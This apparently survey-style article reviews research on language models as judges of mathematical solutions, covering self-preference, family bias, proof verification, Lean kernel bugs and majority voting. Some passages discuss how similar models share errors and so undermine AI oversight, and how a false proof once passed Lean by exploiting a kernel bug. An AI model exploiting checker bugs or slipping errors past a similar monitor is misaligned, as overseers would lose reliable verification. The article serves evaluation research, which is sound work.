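Stephan and colleagues tried to predict their judges' verdicts without working through the mathematics. They trained simple statistical models on the words in each solution and on sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. For four large judges from 2024, models using only the parts of speech predicted 69% to 73% of the verdicts, and models using the words predicted 71% to 76%.

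It is easy to read too much into those figures. The judges chose among four verdicts, so guessing would be right 25% of the time if all four were equally common. They probably weren't, because two good solvers are often both right on easy problems, and always guessing the most common verdict would then do better than 25%. Style is also correlated with correctness. Solutions that go wrong tend to be written differently from those that don't, so even if a judge looked only at the mathematics, its verdicts would be partly predictable from style.

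When one solution in a pair was correct and the other wrong, the judges usually chose the correct one if it came from the solver with the better overall score, in some cases nearly always. If it came from the weaker solver, they often chose it less than 20% of the time. The difference between the two solvers' overall scores accounted for more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy across pairs of solvers.

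Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models express their wrong answers more convincingly. Another explanation has less to do with style. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that strong solvers' errors are harder for judges to detect, so even a judge that considers only the mathematics would miss more of them. And when a weak solver gets a problem right that a strong one gets wrong, the problem may be one that misleads strong models in general, including the judge. The bias toward better solvers does no harm when the goal is only to find out which of two models is better overall. All the large judges consistently picked the better model, even though their verdicts on single solutions were unreliable.

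Two studies of competition and school mathematics come closer to separating presentation from content. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had models grade proofs from the 2025 USA Math Olympiad. One grader, o3-mini, gave its highest marks to QwQ, a model that often writes simpler solutions, and much lower marks to two models that tended to offer several solutions at once or present them chaotically. The paper gives presentation as a likely reason but does not test it separately. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges were lenient toward students' solutions that followed a plausible path or reached the right result. In two of the cases it describes, the judge named the student's key error but deducted too little for it, so better error detection would not have helped.

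A filter for one stylistic feature, such as length, is unlikely to solve the problem. The wrong GSM8K answers that fooled Zhou's judge after training were cleanly laid out and contained arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than the earlier ones, but solutions became longer in the Gemma-3-12B runs that fooled the judge. Having the judge reason before its verdict seems to help more. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges that reason first depend less on surface features such as the length of responses and the order in which they appear.

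### Judging one's own solutions

A judge evaluating its own solution is reading reasoning it has already accepted once. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. On MATH500 problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

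These judges gave a verdict without reasoning. When Chen and colleagues let them reason first, the judges chose their own wrong answers less often, and models trained for long reasoning made this mistake least often.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that such figures lack a control. A judge that got a question wrong may find any wrong answer to it attractive, whoever wrote it. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, kept the correct answer it was compared with, and measured how much of the preference remained. Across four earlier experiments they repeated, judges' uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The result was much the same when they used only wrong answers that agreed with the judge's own.

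In this version of the experiment, self-preference on MATH500 nearly disappeared for most judges. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, giving its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though this comparison rests on only 20 problems. Most of the apparent favouritism therefore seems to come from the judge's inability to solve the question, but some models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, also seem to have a real preference for their own answers.

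### Judging relatives and strangers

If a judge tends to share its own solver's mistakes, a different model could be used as the judge. Lu and colleagues tested how much this helps in a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks, which range from Sudoku to graduate-level science questions. They again measured verifier gain, the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy. To check that it predicts real improvements, they had the solver in each of 144 solver-judge pairs try again until its judge accepted a solution. Verifier gain predicted the improvement better as they raised the limit on attempts from three to ten.

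Models gained least from judging their own solutions, slightly more from judging those of other models in the same family (such as a larger and a smaller Llama 3), and most from judging those of models in other families. Judges that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong solutions that they or models in their family wrote, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while they solve a problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models and 73% of those of DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, since it can write "wait" and carry on as before, but the difference between the families is large. If the models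 do check as they go, a second check by the same model has to find errors that the first one missed.

Training for reasoning had a similar effect within the Qwen families, where Lu and colleagues could compare models before and after it. The trained models were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, though they also rejected fewer correct ones. They gained less from judging their own solutions and more from judging those of other families.

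Some of this pattern would appear even if judges had no bias toward related models. Verifier gain cannot exceed the solver's error rate, so a solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. A strong model judging its own solutions has few errors to catch, and those are hard to see. Many of the solvers it judges from other families are weaker, and their mistakes are more common and more obvious. Lu and colleagues averaged over all the solvers in each group, so their comparison mixes the effect of the judge and solver being related with the effect of the solver's strength.

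*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's bias toward its own model family from the quality of that family's answers by holding the author of the answer fixed and changing the judge. Models from four families compared answers to 194 chat prompts, and no model judged its own answers. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. With the author held fixed, Qwen and Yi each received 7.6 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. Across all four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

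Judges seem to favour answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. On average, they gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, though that does not prove familiarity caused it. The study used chat prompts, which often have no correct answer, so it measures preference and can't show how many wrong solutions a judge would accept from its own family. *Proof or Bluff?* offers a small sign of the same preference in mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with human graders much better than the other two automatic graders did, but it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models.

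### Similar models make similar mistakes

Two models can resemble each other without belonging to the same family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance by how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong option. Since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, they subtract the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies:

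$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each correctly answer half of a set of four-option questions. If the models are unrelated, they will both be right on 25% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 8%, so the expected agreement is 33%. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.40. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

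Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without the answer key. The answers were to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the two models scored 41% and 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a strong judge. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

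Lu and colleagues found the same tendency using a different measure, how similar the solutions' text was. Judges accepted more of a solver's wrong solutions when that solver's solutions were more like their own, whether or not the two models came from the same family.

A judge can behave like this without preferring familiar work. In the solve-and-compare formula, FPR = (1 − *s*)*m*, similar models have a larger *m* because their wrong answers coincide more often. If the judge also misses that pencils come in packs, it will get 25 dollars and accept the solution with that answer, however carefully it does its own calculation first. Committing to an answer first removes the influence of the proposed solution, but it does not prevent mistakes that the judge and the solver share. Zhou acknowledges this limit of the method.

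### Which tasks gain most from checking

In the study by Lu and colleagues, checking raised accuracy most on Sudoku, 3SAT (logic puzzles solved by finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions), GSM8K and AIME competition problems. It helped less with matrix multiplication, common sense, and questions that depend on knowledge of science or social science.

Checking a finished Sudoku or 3SAT solution takes far less work than finding one, but checking a product of two matrices normally means multiplying them again. A judge that doesn't know a chemistry fact is no more able to recognise the right answer than to give it.

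The mathematics problems are harder to explain in this way, because a judge often has to redo much of the calculation. The answer format may contribute, since GSM8K and AIME problems have numerical answers, which seldom match when both models are wrong, while the science, social-science and common-sense questions are multiple-choice. Lu and colleagues add that some models' training data may have included similar AIME problems.

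### When the judge cannot solve the problem

If a judge must solve the problem itself and accept only answers that match its own, its verdict depends on whether it can solve the problem. This works very well with Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics. But a judge that solves only 20% of the problems would accept about 20% of the correct answers. If one in six of its wrong answers matched the solver's, it would also accept 13% of the wrong ones, leaving a discrimination of about 0.07. The method also gives up any advantage checking has over solving. For example, the judge would have to complete a Sudoku itself, even if it could quickly check a finished one.

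Programs add a further difficulty, because two correct programs can look different and there is no short answer to match. Zhou had judges sketch their own algorithm before they scored a program. For each of 120 programming problems, the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. The table shows the share of picks the judge approved minus the share that passed hidden tests. The 0.588 in the first row, for example, means the judge approved about 88% of its picks when only 29% passed.

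| Judge | Scores the programs it sees | Sketches its own algorithm first | Writes its own runnable program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.308 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Committing to its own solution first helped the 8B judge but made the 1.7B judge slightly worse. Most of the 1.7B judge's solutions were wrong, so it was usually comparing the programs with a wrong solution. The two largest judges still had an excess of about 0.2.

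If the judge has to solve the problem anyway, its answer can count as one more attempt. Stephan and colleagues tried this with their pairs of solvers. They either had the judge choose between the two solvers' answers or had it solve the problem itself and took the majority of the three answers. Choosing did not do better on average for any of the judges they compared, and taking the majority was clearly better for two Qwen2.5 models.

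## Judging proofs and research problems that have no short final answer

A proof has no final number for a judge to compare with another. Suppose the task is to prove that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. One solver writes that at least one of the numbers is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 3, and therefore by 6. Another works out 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, and concludes from these three multiples of 6 that the pattern continues. Both solvers reach the same true statement, but only the first proves it.

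Two methods that work on short answers fail on proofs. Voting on the final answer can't distinguish between attempts, because they all end with the statement to be proved. A judge also can't write its own solution and accept only those that match, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common. The judge has to read the argument itself, and a single false step can make the whole proof invalid.

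One response is to judge each step separately and accept the proof only if every step passes. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. Precision rose, but the judge rejected many more correct proofs, so its overall accuracy fell, and judging the whole proof at once worked better. Small errors add up when every step must pass. If a judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, a correct proof with 30 steps has only a 55% chance of passing.

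### A reference solution is not an answer key

Mahdavi and colleagues also wanted to automate their own marking. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write 24 proofs for each of the two hard problems 5 and 6 of the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, and asked GPT-5, a much stronger model, to mark them. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Its accuracy was therefore 85%, even though every proof it accepted was wrong.

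Taking the majority of five judgments did not help. If GPT-5 had an independent 15% chance of accepting a wrong proof on each reading, a majority of five readings would have accepted about one of the 48. The lack of improvement suggests that it missed the same errors on most readings.

Giving GPT-5 a correct solution to compare with didn't help either, which is surprising because an expert's answer greatly improved GPT-4o's marking of financial questions in the study by Krumdick and colleagues. The results for a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B, differed between proofs, where the reference was a marking scheme, and numerical problems, where it was the expected answer.

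| What Qwen3-30B judged | Precision without a reference | Precision with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs | 23% | 24% |
| Solutions ending in a number | 60% | 92% |

When a problem has a numerical answer, a judge with the answer key can compare the two numbers and barely needs to read the solution. With a proof, the judge has to check the reasoning even if it has a reference proof, because a correct proof may take a different route and a wrong one may follow the reference closely until one bad step.

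The judges in *RealMath-Eval* also had a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. They marked 224 handwritten high-school exam answers on topics such as sequences and derivatives. The best of four recent models, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave exactly the expert's mark to 37.9% of the answers, followed by Gemini 3 Pro (37.7%), GPT-5.2 (33.9%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (25.9%). Exact agreement is a strict measure, because being one mark off counts as wrong. But a second person who marked 50 of the answers agreed exactly on 82% and was never two or more marks off, while even Qwen 3.5 Plus was that far off on 26%.

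All four judges did better on language models' solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's exact agreement, for example, rose from 38% to 68%. The students' reasoning was harder for a language model to predict, which may partly explain the difference. Since most tests of judges use model-written solutions, they may overstate how well judges would mark people's work.

### What a judge of proofs may be responding to

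The prompt matters for proofs too. With a general prompt, Qwen3-30B accepted 99.9% of the correct competition proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt written for proofs, it accepted 87% of the correct ones, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

A judge can also score well on a proof-judging test without assessing the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a simple rule on a public set of 292 human-marked proofs. It accepts a proof only if the text contains a row of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with rows of hyphens. A small classifier using a numerical summary of the text reached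 75%, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even the human markers were right only about 90% of the time, so this set can't distinguish between the best judges.

To guard against such shortcuts, the researchers added a second test of solutions with numerical answers. Half the solutions to each problem had the right answer, so a rule based on the topic could do no better than chance. They then trained Qwen3-30B to judge proofs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. On competition proofs, its precision rose from 23% to 54%. On the second test, its precision rose only from 60% to 63%, while the share of solutions with the right answer that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. These figures imply that its discrimination on that test fell from about 0.23 to 0.07.

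So training had mainly made the judge stricter. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect it learned to notice bad style, such as missing justifications, more than mathematical errors. Some of the extra rejections may have been fair, since a solution can reach the right number through poor reasoning, but that would not explain why wrong answers remained so common among the solutions the judge accepted.

An unreliable judge can still help choose among many proofs. For problem 2 of the same olympiad, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs, compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament until 16 remained, and then judged each of those 32 times. The proof with the best average was correct half the time, whereas a version without this extra work never selected a correct one. This result covers only one problem, which GPT-OSS-120B could sometimes solve. Selection could not help on problems 5 and 6, where all 48 candidates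 were wrong.

### Ruling out wrong answers

Nie and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *UQ*, their project on 500 unanswered Stack Exchange questions, many of which call for a proof. They designed their judges, which they call validators, to rule out wrong answers, and left people to confirm the right ones. They made the validators strict because hard questions can look easy, so models tend to produce and approve wrong answers that look promising, and because an expert has to spend time checking every answer that passes.

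The main validator puts an answer through three checks in turn:

1. The model reads the answer, works out what question it seems to address, and compares that with the real question. This catches answers to a different problem.
2. It looks for errors of fact, logic and arithmetic.
3. It judges whether the answer as a whole is correct and complete.

The model repeats each check three times, and the answer moves on only if it passes every time.

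On Humanity's Last Exam, which stood in for the unanswered questions, running only the third check once with o3 gave a precision of 22% and accepted half of the correct answers. Using all three checks raised precision to 31% but accepted only 34% of the correct answers. Repeating everything five times instead of three lowered these figures to 26% and 25%, because the stricter process rejected a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Making this kind of validator stricter therefore does not reliably reduce one type of error in exchange for more of the other.

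They also argue that checking gets easier relative to solving as models improve. On the stand-in exam, o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly about 65% of the time. Those percentages are not comparable, because a judge that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time on the sample of 500 answers used to test the validators. o3's discrimination of 0.34, reported in the first section, is better evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

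The validator passed at least one answer to 144 of the 500 real questions. Experts, including some of the original askers, checked answers to 91 of these and found correct ones for 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the validator did not detect. It used models that reason about the answer, not models that specialise in web search.

Ten in 91 is 11%, well below the o3 validator's 31% precision on the exam. Part of the gap may come from which answers people could check, since it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The rest could come from a lower share of correct answers among the candidates. If the o3 validator's error rates were the same as on the exam, a precision of 11% would mean that only about 4% of the candidate answers were correct.

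### Testing a solution on related problems

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, score a solution by how much it helps a model solve related problems with known answers, instead of asking for a verdict. They call this score consequence-based utility.

Suppose nobody knows the answer to the pencil problem, but someone does know the answer to a similar one. An office needs 90 envelopes, which are sold only in packs of 20 at 4 dollars a pack, so it pays 20 dollars for five packs. A model reads the pencil problem with the 27-dollar solution, then tries to solve the envelope problem. It does this many times, and then many times again with the 25-dollar solution instead. The 27-dollar solution shows the model how to round up to whole packs. The 25-dollar solution may lead it to divide 90 by 20, multiply by 4 and answer 18. If the model gets the envelope problem right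 more often after reading the 27-dollar solution, that solution gets the higher score.

For a candidate solution *C* and *K* related problems, the score is the average success rate:

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{model solves problem } k \mid C \text{ is in the prompt})$$

Son and colleagues tested the method on a new collection, ExpertMath. University mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems for it. They also wrote 122 variants, up to two per problem, which are straightforward for anyone who has understood the original. Each original comes with an expert's solution and nine solutions by language models, four correct and five wrong. People checked the reasoning in all nine. On 38 of the 70 problems, every model that Son and colleagues tried failed, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

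One problem comes down to counting the left cells, which are certain subsets, of a symmetry group called *D*₈. It has 11,504 of them. A wrong solution reduces the problem the same way but counts a different kind of object and gets 170. One variant of the problem replaces *D*₈ with another group, *E*₇, so a model that copies this mistake will probably get the variant wrong too.

The table compares the new score with the marks from 1 to 10 that the same model gives as an ordinary judge. Both methods used 64 runs and about the same amount of text. A solution picked at random from the nine model-written ones would be correct 44% of the time.

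| Model | Top choice correct, as judge | Top choice correct, by utility | AUROC, as judge | AUROC, by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 0.69 | 0.71 |

GPT-OSS-120B's gain of nine points is about six of the 70 original problems, but all four models improved. The improvement was largest for the experts' own solutions, which are often terse. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of the problems, while the utility score ranked it higher on 83%. Utility is less affected by how polished a solution looks, because a polished solution that skips the essential steps gives the model little to use.

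The experiment also gives evidence on whether a judge can recognise a correct solution to a problem it cannot solve. Son and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the model solved them in 64 attempts. When the model acted as an ordinary judge, it gave correct solutions higher marks on average than wrong ones, even on problems it almost never solved. The gap was much smaller on these problems than on easier ones, whereas the gap in utility scores remained mostly intact. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can still judge solutions to some extent when it can barely solve the problems itself. Style may explain part of the result, since the correct solutions to the hardest problems probably came mostly from the strongest systems, and a judge might favour the way those systems write.

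The method needs related problems that have checkable answers and are of the right difficulty. If the model solves them or fails them regardless of which candidate solution it reads, every candidate gets the same score. On a set of easier contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B chose a correct solution 94% of the time as an ordinary judge and 86% of the time by utility. Language models can write the related problems themselves. Utility did far better than ordinary judging on two sets of graduate-level problems, including one with variants written by Gemini 3 Pro (72% against 45% on that set). However, the answers to the variants came from agreement among three models, and another model labelled the candidate solutions, so those results are less certain.

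Every problem in ExpertMath has a short final answer, which made the solutions easier to check. The method could in principle score a proof, but this experiment didn't test that. A proof with the right idea and one fatal gap might help a model with related problems almost as much as a complete proof.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. No group of referees could read 722 research papers nearly that fast.

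OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. By October 10, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider normal for research at this level. These counts are a minimum, because they include only the errors found within four days of the release.

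About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers did. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have their papers checked this way.

### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A Lean file contains a statement, written as code, and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks whether the proof establishes the statement, using only accepted axioms and theorems it has already checked. Confident writing and the author's identity don't affect the result. If a sign error breaks a step, the kernel rejects the proof. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the kernel works correctly.

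Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask before relying on a proof checked in Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them as whether the statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. It applies these questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages.

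A computer can answer the last three questions, though it sometimes has to be a powerful one. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician who wrote the Xena Project post could not compile them on an ordinary machine and had to borrow one with 96 processor cores. The check on axioms matters because a proof could otherwise assume what it is supposed to show. Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package index Reservoir, takes a file with the challenge, a file with the solution and a list of the axioms the solution may use.

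The second kernel guards against bugs in the first. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a definition. The false proof also passed a slightly outdated version of the main independent kernel by exploiting an unrelated bug in it. Lean's developers fixed their bug within an hour of the formal report.

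Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction if standard set theory is sound. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that runs con-leche could still have bugs, so a version in another programming language serves as a further check. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being told to look for one.

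### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Somebody has to compare the two, again without an answer key.

Even a short theorem can be mistranslated into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The Xena Project post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon notice this error. An error that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a very short proof of it. This would happen if the statement required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, since no number meets both conditions.

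An expert would spot either mistake in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Lean's standard mathematical library. In the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means. The Xena Project post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a mistaken definition would probably have made the statement false and impossible to prove.

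The formal theorem can also be correct but narrower than the claim. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper. Artificial Wasteland found the same problem. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

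In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers have to rely on the written arguments for that.

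Checking a theorem in Lean also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, so it can repair a faulty step or prove the theorem differently without anyone noticing. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't invalidate the formal theorem, but someone who wants to learn from the written argument, or build on one of its steps, still needs a judge who can read it.

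## Voting among many answers from one model

When a problem ends in a short answer, an answer vote can take the place of a judge. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency, the version in which one model supplies all the answers. It works as follows:

1. The model solves the problem many times (40 in their experiments). It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
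2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and ignores the reasoning.
3. The program groups equal answers, including ones written differently, such as 1/√3 and √3/3.
4. It returns the answer with the largest group.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. When the model PaLM-540B always chose the most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while another placed the second stop at mile 45, and both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree more often than wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

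### What the vote converges to

Suppose one model answers the pencil problem correctly, with 27 dollars, in 40% of its attempts and answers 25 dollars in 25% of them. A second model answers 27 dollars in 30% of its attempts and 25 dollars in 45%. Each model's remaining answers are scattered. The table shows how often a vote gives the right answer, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | First model: vote is right | Second model: vote is right | Second model: at least one sample is right |
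|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 72% | 29% | 97% |
| 40 | 88% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 97% | 4% | over 99.9% |

With enough samples, voting makes the first model almost always right and the second almost always wrong, because the vote converges to each model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct. If each 27 counts as +1, each 25 as −1 and any other answer as 0, the average approaches the share of 27s minus the share of 25s as the number of samples grows. That difference is +0.15 for the first model and −0.15 for the second.

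*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly this happens. If the model has *A* possible answers and the most frequent one leads the runner-up by a share γ, then after *K* independent samples

$$P(\text{vote returns the most frequent answer}) \ge 1 - (A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

Because γ is squared, halving the lead quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already shown that voting accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. For a set of problems, that limit is the share on which the most frequent answer is correct.

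A model's accuracy alone does not determine which answer wins. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) defines the truth margin as the share of correct answers minus the share of the commonest wrong one. If *p* is the share of correct answers and κ is the fraction of the wrong answers that fall on the commonest error, then

$$\text{truth margin} = p - \kappa(1-p)$$

For the second model, κ is 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. Drawing more samples from the same model never changes the sign of the margin. If the second model's errors were as scattered as the first's, κ would be 0.42 and the margin would be just above zero, so a vote over enough samples would be right even though the model solved the problem only 30% of the time. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer that appears in only 20% of the samples can win if the other 80% are all different.

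### A right answer among the samples, and a wrong vote

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. As more samples are drawn, coverage keeps rising as long as the model has some chance of solving the remaining problems, but the vote's accuracy levels off.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) had already shown a gap between voting accuracy and coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. It tested Minerva, a family of models trained on mathematical text. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 27.6% of MATH problems in one attempt and 43.4% by voting among 256 answers, but its coverage was 84.5%. Voting among 64 answers reached 97% of the accuracy that voting reached with many more.

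The Llama-3-8B-Instruct solutions that Iyengar later analysed apparently came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). As the number of samples per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When voting or a reward model, which is trained to score solutions, picked the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

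In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured the gap with three open reasoning models, the largest being Qwen3-30B, on 150 questions from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests. The table compares the studies and adds a small model that Bay and Yearick (2026) examined in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

| Model and problems | Samples per problem | Vote is right | At least one sample is right |
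|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 62B, MATH | 256 | 43.4% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 128 MATH problems | 10,000 | 41.4% (vote or reward model) | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 45% | 88% |
| Three reasoning models, 2025–26 contests | 16 | 78.4% | 87.7% |

The gap for the reasoning models is only nine points, partly because they are better and partly because 16 samples give a rare correct answer less chance to appear. When their vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among the samples could have corrected only those cases.

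Coverage also overstates what a perfect judge could recover, because some samples reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read some of Minerva's solutions to problems it answered correctly only once in 256 samples, and estimated that 30% of these solutions were right by luck or faulty reasoning. They estimated that Minerva's coverage without such cases was above 68%, still far higher than its voting accuracy. Coverage is even less informative on multiple-choice questions, since a model that guesses among four options will almost certainly hit the right one within a few dozen attempts.

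More samples from the same model rarely correct a wrong vote. Ma and Zhang drew eight more answers to each question and replaced the original vote only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer. When the original vote was wrong, the new answers replaced it in only 4.5% of cases. In 31%, at least five of the new answers repeated the mistake, and in most of the others the new answers were too divided for five to agree.

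Having the same model write programs that compute the answer worked better. When at least six of eight programs agreed on a different answer, switching to it corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Writing a program changes how the model reaches an answer, which can change its most frequent answer, but the experiment did not isolate the cause of the improvement.

### Problems on which voting does harm

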